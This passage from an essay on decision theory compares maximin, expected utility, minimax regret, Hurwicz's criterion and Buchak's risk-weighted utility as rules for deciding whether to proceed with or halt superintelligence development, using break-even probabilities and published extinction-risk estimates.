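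Price also describes the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals in the booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them, and all seven crew members died. NASA's managers had aimed for a catastrophic failure risk of one in 100,000 launches, while engineers put the actual risk at about one in 100. For AI, Price suggests a much stricter standard from commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in 10 million flights. He calls this a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from a technology that threatens the whole species.

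It is crude, because a flight has no obvious counterpart in AI development. The bar would also be far lower if it fell in exact proportion to the number of deaths. A flight with a one in 10 million chance of an accident that kills 200 people causes 1/50,000 of an expected death. A threat to eight billion people would cause the same expected harm if its probability were about one in 400 trillion. Price doesn't propose this, but it shows that almost any extinction scenario would meet a bar that depends only on severity.

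Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, prevents this with a minimum standard of evidence that every threat must meet, however severe. Once a threat meets that standard, the more severe it is, the less further evidence is needed to justify a precaution. The claim that 5G phone networks cause serious illness does not meet the standard, because it has no credible scientific basis. Hopster admits that the boundary may be vague, but thinks there are clear cases on either side of it.

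Price's argument is convincing against the people he was answering, who dismiss the risk of extinction from AI. But it is about which dangers deserve attention, and it applies just as well to extinction caused by a war over a halt, or by a pandemic that superintelligence would have stopped. Tan describes the losses from delayed deployment as finite and recoverable, which would justify a higher standard of proof for those who want to proceed. The losses are finite and recoverable only if the delay doesn't itself end in catastrophe.

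For a single company or country, the threats on the two sides are almost equally credible. If it accepts that its own superintelligence might be uncontrollable, it must accept that a rival's might be too, and several rivals are trying to build one.

If everyone observed a worldwide halt, the threats would look less equal. Extinction from superintelligence requires people to build it and fail to control it. Extinction from a halt would usually require more to go wrong, such as a dispute escalating into a nuclear war that killed everyone, or a disaster that only superintelligence could have stopped. But such events are not fantasies like Pascal's vengeful god. Rendall and colleagues warn that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. They were arguing that the danger of superintelligence should be taken seriously, but a permanent halt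 might also have dangers that nobody has imagined.

### Whether this lets probability back in

Maximin can give different recommendations from the same probability estimates, depending on how likely a threat must be to count as credible. Suppose the chance of extinction is roughly 5% if people proceed and 0.1% if they hold back. If the threshold is 1%, the danger of holding back is left out of the table, and maximin favours holding back. If it is 0.01%, both dangers count and the options tie. If it is 10%, neither counts, and maximin favours proceeding, because 100 is better than 60.

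Steel has a rule that would help to set the threshold. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he requires a version of the precautionary principle to be consistent, meaning that it must not also recommend against the precaution it calls for. He says decision-makers should choose the least demanding standard of evidence that meets this requirement. In the example, that puts the threshold just above 0.1%, where extinction from superintelligence counts and extinction from a halt does not. This avoids paralysis and is less arbitrary than picking 1% because that sounds sensible. But it works only because extinction is more likely from superintelligence than from a halt, and people have to know that before they can set the threshold.

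A person can dismiss the 5G story without reliable probabilities, so dismissing it is compatible with maximin. Setting a likelihood threshold that one serious threat meets and another doesn't is different, because it requires comparing how likely they are. People who have made that comparison could simply choose the option less likely to end in catastrophe. If they were confident that proceeding carried a risk of at least 1% and a halt a risk of less than 1%, they could choose the halt without knowing either risk precisely.

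Choosing the option with the lowest chance of extinction is no longer maximin, though, and it has a serious drawback. If proceeding had a 5% chance of ending in extinction and holding back had a 4.9% chance, someone following this rule would give up every benefit of superintelligence to lower the risk by a tenth of a percentage point. Anyone who thinks the benefits could be worth more than that reduction has to weigh them against the probabilities.

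## Checking the verdict against expected utility: Harsanyi's objection

Someone who weighs the benefits of superintelligence against the chance of extinction is using expected utility. Say the chance of extinction is 5% if we proceed and 4.9% if we hold back, and a world with superintelligence is worth 100 and today's world 99. Proceeding then has the higher expected utility, at 95 compared with about 94.1 (0.951 × 99) for holding back. Harsanyi thought every rational chooser should reason this way. In his 1975 review of *A Theory of Justice*, he recalls that maximin was the leading rule for choice under uncertainty from the mid-1940s to the mid-1950s, and lost that position as theorists noticed how often it recommended unacceptable decisions.

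### The New York and Chicago jobs

In Harsanyi's example, you live in New York and have two job offers. One is a tedious, badly paid job in New York. The other is an interesting, well-paid job in Chicago, but you would have to fly there the next day, and the plane might crash.

| Option | The plane crashes | The plane lands safely |
|---|---|---|
| New York job | A poor job, but alive | A poor job, but alive |
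| Chicago job | Death | An excellent job, and alive |

Someone following maximin has to take the New York job, however unlikely a crash is and however much better the Chicago job would be. Harsanyi called this highly irrational. He added that a person who took maximin seriously could never cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married, and would soon end up in a mental institution.

This table has the same structure as the one for superintelligence, with taking the Chicago job in place of proceeding. If the utilities are also the same, taking the job has the higher expected utility unless the chance of a crash is above 40%.

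Harsanyi had to assume that you run no risk of dying if you stay in New York. Without that assumption, death is the worst outcome of both jobs, so maximin ranks them equally. It also ranks crossing a street and staying home equally if you could die at home. In practice, maximin would often permit any choice, which is no better as advice than forbidding people to leave the house.

Harsanyi attributed the problem to maximin's violation of continuity, the assumption that a small enough chance of even the worst outcome is worth taking. If the plane could not crash, you would choose Chicago. If the chance of a crash rose from zero to one in a trillion, a difference nobody could detect, a follower of maximin would switch to New York. Raising the chance further to 99% would not change that choice, though the difference would matter to everyone.

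Harsanyi accepted that maximin sometimes gives reasonable advice, but claimed that it does so only when the option it picks has the highest expected utility, or close to it. The tenant who owes $500 in rent is one such case. If eviction is worth 0, paying the rent 95, and paying it with money to spare 100, expected utility also favours the safe option unless the chance of the bad circumstance is below 5%. When the two rules differ substantially, he thought, maximin always gives bad advice.

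Harsanyi therefore wanted people in the original position to use expected utility and to assume an equal chance of being anyone, which leads them to the principle of average utility. He had published this argument in the 1950s, before Rawls's first paper on the subject. He justified the equal chances partly by the principle of insufficient reason and partly by the moral principle that everyone's interests deserve the same weight. The moral justification does not apply to AI risk, because fairness between people gives no reason to treat extinction and survival as equally likely.

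### Deriving the break-even probability

To see whether Harsanyi's objection applies to AI, we need to know when expected utility favours proceeding. Let *G* be the gain that people forgo by holding back, which is the value of the good future minus the value of today's world. Let *L* be the loss they avoid, which is the value of today's world minus the value of extinction. Compared with holding back, proceeding gains *G* with probability 1 − *p* and loses *L* with probability *p*. It has the higher expected utility when:

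(1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *L*

which simplifies to *p* < *G*/(*G* + *L*). The right-hand side is the break-even probability.

| Extinction | Today's world | Good future | *G* | *L* | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 100 | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| 0 | 99 | 100 | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| −10,000 | 60 | 100 | 40 | 10,060 | About 0.4% |

Only the ratio of *L* to *G* matters, so valuing extinction at −10,000 and today's world at 60 is equivalent to valuing extinction at 0 and today's world at about 99.6.

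Many estimates of the risk are above the lower two thresholds. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey gave 5%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI that outperforms humans at every task is developed. It also cites Yoshua Bengio's estimate of a 20% chance of catastrophe. The median superforecaster's 0.38% is just below the lowest threshold. Very few estimates are above 40%.

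Expected utility alone may therefore favour holding back, and Harsanyi's example is a poor guide to such a case. About one flight in 10 million has a serious accident, so a person who flies to Chicago for a better job shows only that they consider death less than about 10 million times as bad as missing out on the job. They could consistently refuse a plane with a one in 20 chance of crashing, as almost everyone would.

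The calculation is slightly different for companies and countries in a race. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) analyzes when two rivals would keep an agreement to hold back. It assumes a 10% chance of catastrophe without one, on the grounds that the survey's 5% is too low for this purpose because respondents had allowed for the possibility that countries would cooperate. If winning the race is worth 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement, breaking it has the higher expected value only for a player who is at least 74% sure of winning. This counts losing the race as no better than catastrophe, so at 74% breaking the agreement is worth 0.9 × 0.74 × 1.5, or about 1, the same as keeping it. A player certain of winning would break the agreement at the same 10% risk, so the result depends heavily on the possibility of losing.

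### What the benefits are made of

The ratio of *L* to *G* depends on what people would gain from advanced AI. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. If the risk is 2% a year, the expected loss from using the AI for a year is 2% × 6 = 12% of a year's consumption and the gain is only 10%, so society should stop at once. If the risk is 1%, the expected loss is only 6%, so society should continue until people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten times what they consume in a year.

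How long that takes depends on how quickly the value of extra wealth falls as people get richer. Economists measure this with a coefficient of risk aversion, which is higher when the value falls faster.

| Coefficient | Years of using the AI | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

(These figures assume a risk of 1% a year. Jones says that he made up the yearly risks for illustration.)

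With a coefficient of 2 or more, no amount of wealth can raise utility above a fixed ceiling. Jones's figures imply that, with a coefficient of 2, today's consumption already provides six sevenths of the utility of infinite wealth. On the scale from 0 to 100, today's world is then worth at least 86, so even infinite wealth could not justify a single gamble with more than about a 14% risk of extinction. With a coefficient of 3, the limit is about 8%. Growiec and Prettner similarly find that, with realistic risk aversion, a planner may prefer not to develop AI that can do all human work if the risk of extinction can't be eliminated. This result changes only if utility has no ceiling.

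Longer lives are an exception because they are measured in the same units as the lives at risk and lose value more slowly than wealth does. Jones finds that large extinction risks can become acceptable if AI greatly reduces mortality. In Bostrom's simplest model, a risk of up to 97% is acceptable for the same reason. A LessWrong discussion, *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs growth*, compares Jones's cutoffs to Aaronson's Faust parameter. One complaint in the discussion is that Jones leaves out the real arguments against extinction and so overvalues options that risk it, which would mean the true cutoffs are lower.

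### Everyday choices and large ones

Rawls never recommended maximin for choosing a job. In the plane example, only his third condition holds. The first fails because airlines have good accident statistics, and the second fails because the example assumes you care a great deal about the better job. The example is therefore not a counterexample to Gardiner's principle, which requires all three conditions.

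Some of Harsanyi's other examples were about sharing, such as whether a doctor with one dose of an antibiotic should give it to an otherwise healthy patient or to one dying of cancer. Rawls gave these a different reply in 1974, saying that maximin was "a macro not a micro principle". Harsanyi answered in a postscript that this was "a singularly inept defense". He pointed out that a country dividing its medical budget faces the same question as the doctor, and asked whether Rawls believed that the principles of morality change above some number of people.

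Harsanyi's point also applies to maximin as a decision rule. A government that banned all air travel to avoid crashes would be making the same mistake as the person who stays in New York, on a larger scale. The scale of the decision about superintelligence is therefore no reason to use maximin. Nor is the irreversibility of extinction, since death in a plane crash is also irreversible. A defender of maximin has to rely on Rawls's conditions for using it, which the decision about superintelligence meets only in part.

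That leaves Harsanyi's more general question of why anyone should choose a theory that "often does much worse, and never does any better" than its rival. A defender of maximin will say that expected utility needs a probability, and that nobody has a reliable one for an AI catastrophe.

### Infinite risk aversion

Economists often complain that maximin makes sense only for someone with infinite risk aversion. Suppose a coin flip will decide whether you earn $50,000 or $100,000 a year. The average is $75,000, but a risk-averse person would accept a lower guaranteed income instead. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, the coin flip is worth a guaranteed income of about $66,700. With a coefficient of 10, it is worth about $54,000, and with a coefficient of 100, about $50,400. As the coefficient increases without limit, the figure approaches $50,000, the worst outcome, which is the only one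 that matters under maximin. Richard Musgrave, one of the critics Rawls answered in 1974, thought that people with less extreme attitudes would accept a somewhat lower minimum for the chance of larger gains.

Sunstein thinks this complaint is mistaken because it presupposes probabilities. We can tell how risk-averse someone is from their choice about a coin flip because we know the odds. If nobody knows the odds, a person who prefers a certain $51,000 might be extremely risk-averse or might just expect the worse result. He accepts that the complaint has some force under bounded uncertainty if the whole range is low, for example if the chance of a terrible outcome is between 0.02% and 0.05%. Serious estimates for AI cover a much wider and mostly higher range.

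Rawls likewise put his trustees' caution down to the interests they had to protect, and denied that they had an unusual fear of uncertainty.

These replies show that the label doesn't apply, but part of the complaint doesn't depend on probabilities. In Rawls's own counterexample, giving up a chance of a million to be sure of a millionth looks excessive even if nobody knows the odds. The defence therefore depends on his second condition, that the chooser cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, as well as his first, that the probabilities can't be reliably known.

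### Whether choices reveal probabilities

Followers of Savage reject Sunstein's premise. One of them, the economist Milton Friedman, denied any valid distinction between risk and uncertainty, arguing that we can treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event.

Harsanyi illustrates this view with an election. He offers you a choice between $100 if candidate X wins and $100 if X loses. Both bets are free, so it would be irrational to refuse both. If you bet on X, you are treating X's chance of winning as at least 50%, and if you bet against X, as at most 50%. Harsanyi thinks that followers of maximin also choose probabilities without admitting it, because they behave as if the worst possibility were certain or nearly so, and that they are still responsible for a foolish decision even if they never named a number.

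This runs into difficulty if the example also offers a third option, $1 for certain. Both bets could pay nothing, so a follower of maximin takes the dollar. Someone who cared only about the average payment would prefer the dollar to the bet on X only if X's chance of winning was below 1%, and to the bet against X only if X's chance of losing was below 1%. These can't both be true, so the follower of maximin is not acting on any single set of probabilities, even an absurdly pessimistic one.

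Harsanyi would see this as further evidence that maximin is irrational. The proof that people must act as if they had probabilities applies only to those who meet certain conditions, which he thought any rational person would meet. One condition is that they prefer a chance at a more valuable prize to an equal chance at a less valuable one. Maximin violates this because it ranks a bet that pays $200 if X wins no higher than a bet that pays $100 if X wins, since both have the same worst outcome. A defender of maximin can fix this case with a tie-breaking rule, but still has to deny that taking the sure dollar is irrational.

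Even if every official has a personal probability of AI catastrophe, someone still has to decide whose probability to use. If today's world is worth 99, an official who puts the chance at 0.5% should proceed and one who puts it at 10% should hold back, and both may satisfy all of Savage's conditions. Harsanyi accepted that equally intelligent and well-informed utilitarians could disagree in this way. He preferred that to rigid rules, which he thought could not do justice to complicated moral problems. His attitude is reasonable when you are deciding whether to take a flight to Chicago, because you are risking your own life. It is less satisfactory when a company acts on its own probability and puts everyone else at risk.

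Rawls thought that people could justify a cautious choice more easily to their descendants. Harsanyi objected that descendants could legitimately complain if an ancestor's excessive concern for the worst-off had deprived them of a life-saving drug. People who die of diseases that superintelligence would have cured could make a similar complaint about a halt. But if superintelligence causes extinction, no descendants will exist to complain, so counting descendants' complaints would bias the decision towards taking the risk.

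### Rejecting continuity

Daskal (2015), in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity*, argues that continuity is central to the disagreement between Rawls and Harsanyi, and that the most natural reply for a follower of Rawls is to reject it. On this view, some outcomes are so much worse than others that no gain could make up for any increase in their probability. Daskal observes that Rawls's second condition then becomes unnecessary, because how much people want the gains no longer matters, as on Aldred's reading.

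He doubts that such sharp breaks in value are plausible, even for the things Rawls most wanted to protect, though he thinks they might support part of Rawls's principle of equal liberty. People cross roads for trivial reasons. They also take painkillers for headaches, which makes sense once the risk of a serious side effect is small enough.

A sharp break in value is more plausible for human survival than for one person's career or health. But someone who rejects continuity for this reason should minimize the chance of extinction, which is a different rule from maximin. Since most large policies probably have some tiny effect on that chance, the rule would decide almost every choice between them.

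Daskal mentions a weaker view, that it may make sense to act as if there were a sharp break even if there isn't one. A company's board might accept in theory that a one-in-a-trillion risk of extinction is worth taking for a cure for cancer, but still refuse to discuss such trades because it expects to underestimate the risk when a profitable product is at stake. Harsanyi could accept this policy, since the argument for it is that it leads to better results on average.

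### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

Expected utility satisfies continuity, but a very unlikely event can still dominate the decision if the loss is large enough. Weitzman (2009) proved a result of this kind, the "dismal theorem", in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*.

He asked how much people should give up now to have a little more in a future where a disaster might leave them very poor. If the possible outcomes followed a bell curve and people knew its spread, extreme disasters would be so improbable that the answer would be finite. But people have to estimate the spread from limited evidence, so they must allow for it being larger than it looks. Averaging over the possible spreads produces a curve with a fat tail, on which the probability of a disaster falls relatively slowly as its size increases.

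Suppose consumption falls to e^(−*y*) of its present level, so that a larger *y* is a worse disaster. In the tail, the probability shrinks roughly in proportion to *y*^(−*k*), where *k* is higher if people know more. The value of an extra unit of consumption grows as e^(*ay*), where *a* is the coefficient of risk aversion. If *k* is 10 and *a* is 2, multiplying *y*^(−*k*) by e^(*ay*) gives about 0.002 when *y* is 5, 0.05 when *y* is 10 and 23,000 when *y* is 20, and the product continues to grow without limit. A higher *k* delays this growth but does not prevent it. The expected value of an extra unit of future consumption is therefore infinite.

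To avoid the conclusion that people should sacrifice everything, Weitzman made the answer finite by setting a minimum level of consumption. This minimum depends on how highly a society values its own survival. If that value is 100 times annual consumption per person, the minimum is about 1% of today's consumption, and if it is 1,000 times, about 0.1%. Nobody knows the right value, and the results can depend heavily on it. Weitzman described the theorem as a "generalized precautionary principle" for situations in which the possible losses have no known limit, and thought it irresponsible to set small, imprecise probabilities to zero. The economist William Nordhaus (2010) replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions concerning the structure of the uncertainty and people's aversion to risk.

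Weitzman included "runaway computer systems" in a short list of disasters that might be as bad as the worst climate change, though in 2009 he considered climate change the most worrying. His theorem does not apply directly to the table for superintelligence, where extinction has a fixed value, but a similar problem arises if nobody knows what that value should be. Changing it from −10,000 to −10 million lowers the break-even probability from 0.4% to about one in 250,000. As the loss increases without limit, the break-even probability approaches zero, and someone who maximizes expected utility, like a follower of maximin, holds back for almost any chance of catastrophe.

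Counting future people can easily produce losses of this size. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) discusses an example from Bostrom in which there is a 1% chance that civilization will eventually support 10⁵² happy lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by a billionth of a percentage point would then save 10³⁹ lives in expectation, far more than a government could save in any other way. The paper points out that the standard axioms of expected utility do not require anyone to maximize the expected number of lives saved, even if each life is equally valuable. A person's utility can flatten out as the number of lives saved grows, but the person then has to decide where the flattening begins, and that choice affects the break-even probability.

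Philosophers call it fanaticism when improbable but extreme possibilities dominate a decision. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023), which is about people who are unsure which ethical theory is right, observes that maximin is fanatical too. Maximin is worse than expected utility in this respect, because a one-in-a-billion chance can settle a decision even if the worst outcome is only slightly worse than the alternative, whereas under expected utility the stakes must be extreme.

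This problem affects arguments about AI less than one might expect. If the chance of catastrophe is 5%, as the median researcher thought, valuing today's world at 96 is enough to justify caution, without counting 10⁵² future lives. Fanaticism becomes a serious concern if the true probability is closer to one in a billion and defenders of a halt still say the stakes justify one.

### How much maximin could cost

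Harsanyi's objection defeats maximin as a general rule, as Rawls agreed. It also defeats any policy of applying maximin to AI even after good evidence has shown the danger to be negligible. That leaves the current situation, in which estimates of the danger are unreliable and fall on both sides of many people's break-even probability.

Harsanyi insisted only that the basic principles of morality be exactly right. He allowed that maximin could be useful as an approximation, for example in studies of income tax. If a study using maximin put the best top rate at 50%, a utilitarian could infer that the right rate was no higher, and probably a little lower. A government deciding about superintelligence can also manage with a good approximation, so it should ask how much expected utility it might lose by following maximin.

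If today's world is worth 99, holding back loses at most 1 point, even if superintelligence is perfectly safe. Proceeding loses 19 points on average if the chance of catastrophe is 20%. Maximin is then a very good approximation to maximizing expected utility for anyone who can't tell whether the chance is 0.1% or 20%, and Harsanyi's objection has little force.

If today's world is worth 60, the expected value of holding back is 39 points lower than that of proceeding when the chance of catastrophe is 1%, and 10 points higher when the chance is 50%. Maximin might be a very large mistake here, but expected utility can't be used to choose between the two options until someone picks a probability. This case applies to many people who hope that superintelligence will end disease and ageing, especially if they expect a halt to last for decades.

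## Rules between maximin and expected utility

Someone who values today's world at 60 and has no reliable probability of catastrophe can use a rule between maximin and expected utility. Decision theorists have proposed several, which differ mainly in how much the chooser needs to know about the probabilities.

### Weighing the worst outcome against the best

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a rule for cases in which, as *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) puts it, the evidence is too sparse for anyone to assign probabilities. The chooser picks a weight *w* between 0 and 1 for each option's worst outcome and gives the rest of the weight to its best outcome:

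Score = *w* × worst outcome + (1 − *w*) × best outcome

In the table for superintelligence, proceeding scores (1 − *w*) × 100 and holding back always scores 60, so holding back wins when *w* is above 0.4. A weight of 1 gives maximin. (Some writers attach the weight to the best outcome instead, and call it a coefficient of optimism.)

The 0.4 matches the break-even probability of 40% because, with only two columns, *w* enters the sum just as the probability of catastrophe would. But *w* expresses how pessimistic the chooser is, whereas a probability is a judgement about AI that evidence can correct. Two ministers who set *w* at 0.39 and 0.41 will make opposite decisions, and no discovery about superintelligence could show which of them was wrong.

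According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), Hurwicz worked out in 1951 which rules depend only on the best and worst outcomes, and Kenneth Arrow seems to have helped him refine the result. Such rules have an advantage over leximin because redescribing the possibilities can't change their verdict. Splitting a column of the decision table in two leaves every option's best and worst outcomes the same.

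The drawback is that the rule ignores every outcome between the best and the worst. In the earlier table, where a pandemic causes extinction unless people have a controllable superintelligence, the worst outcome of both options is 0, and the best is 100 for proceeding and 60 for holding back. With a weight of 0.99 on the worst outcome, proceeding scores 1 and holding back scores 0.6. The rule therefore requires even someone almost as pessimistic as a follower of maximin to proceed, however unlikely the pandemic is.

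### Minimizing regret

Minimax regret, which Hansson compared with maximin in the case of the dying lake, doesn't need probabilities either. It favours the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how far an option falls short of the best one in the same circumstances. In the table for superintelligence, the maximum regret is 40 for holding back and 60 for proceeding, so the rule favours holding back. If today's world is worth only 45, the figures become 55 and 45, and the rule favours proceeding. The two options tie when today's world is worth 50.

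Minimax regret therefore takes account of how much people give up, which maximin does not. Suppose holding back keeps today's world, worth 1, while proceeding leads to a world worth either 100 or 0. The most someone could regret is 99 if they hold back and 1 if they proceed, so a follower of minimax regret proceeds. Rawls also thought a rational person should take a gamble when the possible gain is huge and the possible loss tiny.

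Lecture slides from TU Delft (2010) attribute the rule to Savage and recommend it to elected officials, who may have to justify their decisions afterwards. This is a poor reason to use it for AI risk, because nobody would be left to demand a justification after human extinction.

A single improbable scenario can also reverse the verdict of minimax regret. In the table with the pandemic, holding back has a regret of 100 if superintelligence is controllable and the pandemic comes, while proceeding has a regret of at most 60, so the rule now favors proceeding. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, objects that people should not ignore every possible regret except the largest. She adds that if the rule applies only when one scenario involves serious regret, it will not apply to most decisions.

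A stranger problem is that adding an option nobody would choose can change which option the rule favours. Suppose a government could also run a crash programme, worth 130 if superintelligence is controllable, because the benefits arrive years sooner, and −20 if it isn't, because people survive under permanent tyranny. The largest regrets are now 60 for proceeding, 70 for holding back and 80 for the crash programme. Adding the crash programme therefore makes the rule rank proceeding above holding back. Many theorists would reject the rule for this reason alone. But Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, argues that someone who doesn't know the probabilities should look for a robust choice, and that robustness legitimately depends on the context of the choice.

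### Using a range of probabilities

Many people prefer bets with known probabilities to bets with unknown ones, which is called ambiguity aversion. In an example Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961, one urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. People who can win $100 by drawing a red ball often prefer the first urn, and they still prefer it if the prize is for drawing a black one. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn explains both preferences, since red and black can't both have less than a 50% chance.

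In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published a rule that fits this behaviour. The chooser works out each option's expected utility for every probability in a range, notes the lowest result, and picks the option whose lowest result is highest:

Value of an option = its lowest expected utility across the range

If the range for red in the second urn runs from 30% to 70%, the rule treats a bet on either colour as having a 30% chance of winning. For superintelligence, it values proceeding at 100 × (1 − the top of the range), so it favours holding back when the top is above 40%. The rule gives the same answers as maximin if the range runs from 0 to 100%, and the same answers as expected utility if it is a single figure.

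A chooser can also apply minimax regret to a range of probabilities, and may get a different answer. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) describes a doctor who must either monitor a patient or treat the patient aggressively, without knowing the probability of illness. Monitoring is best if the patient is healthy and worst if the patient is ill, while treatment gives the same middling result in both cases. The payoffs follow the same pattern as in the table for superintelligence, with treatment in place of holding back. Manski showed in 2018 that minimax regret favours treatment when the midpoint of the range is above the break-even probability. If someone took 0.38% and 50% as the limits for AI catastrophe, the midpoint would be about 25%, which is below break-even, so minimax regret would favour proceeding. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule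 would favour holding back, because it uses the top of the range, 50%, which is above break-even.

Their rule gives whoever sets the top of the range great influence over the decision. If a committee includes Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.99% in the range, anyone who values today's world at more than 0.01 has to hold back, which is practically the same as maximin. The rule also ignores the rest of the range. If the chance of catastrophe is somewhere from 0 to 41%, a chooser who values today's world at 60 must hold back, just as they would if the range were 39% to 41%.

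### Leaving room for the unforeseen

A decision table normally has no column for possibilities that nobody has thought of. Dominitz and Manski add one, a residual state for "none of the above". They also give every column a degree of membership between 0 and 1, instead of following the usual practice of either including or excluding it. The degrees need not add up to one, so a chooser can take one threat more seriously without taking any other less seriously.

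To combine this with minimax regret, the chooser multiplies each regret by the membership of its column. If the pandemic columns have a membership of 0.5 and the others have 1, the largest weighted regret from holding back falls from 100 to 50. That is less than the 60 from proceeding, so the rule favours holding back. The same weighting doesn't work for maximin. If every outcome in a table is positive, a column with a membership of 0 should make no difference, but multiplying its outcomes by 0 makes it the worst case for every option.

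Nobody knows what the options are worth in the residual state, so Dominitz and Manski require only limits on how much better one could be than the other. They use this approach to model the precautionary principle. In doing so they follow Grant and Quiggin, who argued that precaution makes sense when one option is well understood, the other depends heavily on unknown unknowns, and most surprises are unpleasant. Suppose today's world is worth 45, so that ordinary minimax regret favours proceeding. If the residual state has a membership of 0.6, and holding back could be up to 100 better there, the largest weighted regret from proceeding rises from 45 to 60. That exceeds the 55 from holding back, so the rule now favours holding back.

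Precaution is harder to justify if the chooser adds up weighted values instead of comparing regrets. Holding back is then clearly better only if its smallest possible advantage in the residual state, once weighted, exceeds the total advantage of proceeding in all the other states.

In the model, the case for precaution depends on which option could bring worse surprises, and for AI that is open to dispute. Nobody can rule out unimagined benefits from superintelligence or unimagined dangers from a permanent halt. If proceeding could also be up to 100 better in the residual state, both options have a largest weighted regret of 60, so they tie. Dominitz and Manski do not yet know whether real decision-makers can supply degrees of membership, and they plan to ask some.

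### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

The philosopher Lara Buchak keeps exact probabilities but allows people to be more cautious with them than expected utility permits. Her method starts from an option's worst outcome and adds each improvement on it, multiplied by a function *r* of the probability of doing at least that well. For an option with two outcomes:

Risk-weighted utility = worse outcome + *r*(chance of the better one) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

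If *r* leaves probabilities unchanged, the rule is the same as expected utility. A cautious person might square them, so that a 90% chance counts as 81% and a 10% chance as 1%. In Buchak's example, a student can go to law school, with a 99% chance of a career worth 1, or to music school, with a 10% chance of a career worth 10. Failure is worth 0 in both cases. Music school has a slightly higher expected utility, 1 against 0.99. If the student squares the chances, law school is worth 0.98 and music school 0.1, and law school would still rank higher if success in music were worth 90.

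With squared chances, proceeding with superintelligence is worth (1 − *p*)² × 100. This is below 60 when *p* is above about 23%. Under expected utility, the value is below 60 only when *p* is above 40%.

| Rule | Hold back if today's world is worth 60 and... | Hold back if today's world is worth 99 and... |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | In every case | In every case |
| Hurwicz | The weight on the worst outcome is above 0.4 | The weight is above 0.01 |
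| Minimax regret, no probabilities | In every case | In every case |
| Minimax regret over a range | The midpoint is above 40% | The midpoint is above 1% |
| Maximin over a range | The top is above 40% | The top is above 1% |
| Buchak, chances squared | *p* is above 23% | *p* is above 0.5% |
| Expected utility | *p* is above 40% | *p* is above 1% |

The choice of rule matters most to people who hope for a great deal from superintelligence.

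Savage's followers object that Buchak's theory violates one of his conditions, but most people's choices violate it too. Suppose a lottery has 100 tickets. The first choice is between $1 million for certain and a ticket that pays nothing if it is number 1, $5 million if it is between 2 and 11, and $1 million otherwise. The second is between a ticket that pays $1 million if it is between 1 and 11 and one that pays $5 million if it is between 2 and 11, with both paying nothing otherwise. The two options in each choice pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, so on Savage's view those tickets should make no difference, and anyone who takes the certain million should also take the million on tickets 1 to 11. As Ahmed notes in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, most people switch to the $5 million option in the second choice. Someone who squares the chances and values $5 million twice as much as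 $1 million would do the same.

The theory's main limitation for AI is that it needs a figure for *p*, which people lack. It also doesn't settle how cautious to be, since Buchak thinks a wide range of attitudes to risk is reasonable. These attitudes matter less when people repeat a gamble many times, because gains and losses even out, but they matter a great deal in a single choice with an extremely bad worst case, such as the decision about superintelligence.

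### Two grounds for worrying about the worst case

Someone might pay special attention to worst cases because the probabilities are unknown, or because bad outcomes deserve extra weight even when the probabilities are known. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* calls the first ground ambiguity aversion and the second risk avoidance. The two often lead to the same behaviour. For example, Buchak (2023) shows in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* that either can be a good reason to divide a donation among several charities.

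The two rules can recommend different actions when the evidence improves. Suppose two officials both value today's world at 60 and both hold back. The first holds back because the chance of catastrophe might be as high as 50%, and the second because she squares the chances and her best estimate is 30%. If researchers then establish that the chance is exactly 30%, the first official should proceed, because 30% is below his break-even probability of 40%. The second should still hold back, because her break-even probability is 23%.

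Buchak argues that risk avoidance is the better foundation for both the difference principle and the precautionary principle, because it identifies the ethical facts that their supporters care about. This seems right about extinction, since few people who fear AI catastrophe would feel much better if they learned that its probability was exactly 30%. But if she is right, Rawls's first condition does little to justify caution, and his defenders have to rely on the stakes.

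### Choosing for people whose attitudes are unknown

Buchak thinks people can be as bold as they like in decisions about their own careers, but should be more careful on behalf of others. Under her Risk Principle, anyone who chooses for another person without knowing that person's attitude to risk should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. In her example, a carpool driver finds that the back seatbelts are broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to drive without the belts, but can fix them and arrive late without asking, even if all the passengers would have preferred to set off on time.

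Buchak applies the principle to climate policy using invented numbers. Unlimited emissions carry a 5% chance of a disaster worth −10,000 to future people and a 95% chance of a prosperous life worth 500. Strict limits reduce the chance of disaster to 1%, but life without a disaster is then worth 0. Unlimited emissions have the higher expected utility, −25 against −100. If future people instead weight good outcomes by their probability raised to the power of 2.5, strict limits score higher, at about −248 against −764. This attitude gives the worse half of the possibilities nearly five times the weight of the better half. Buchak tentatively puts it close to the limit of reasonable caution. Maximin is well past that limit because it gives the better possibilities no weight.

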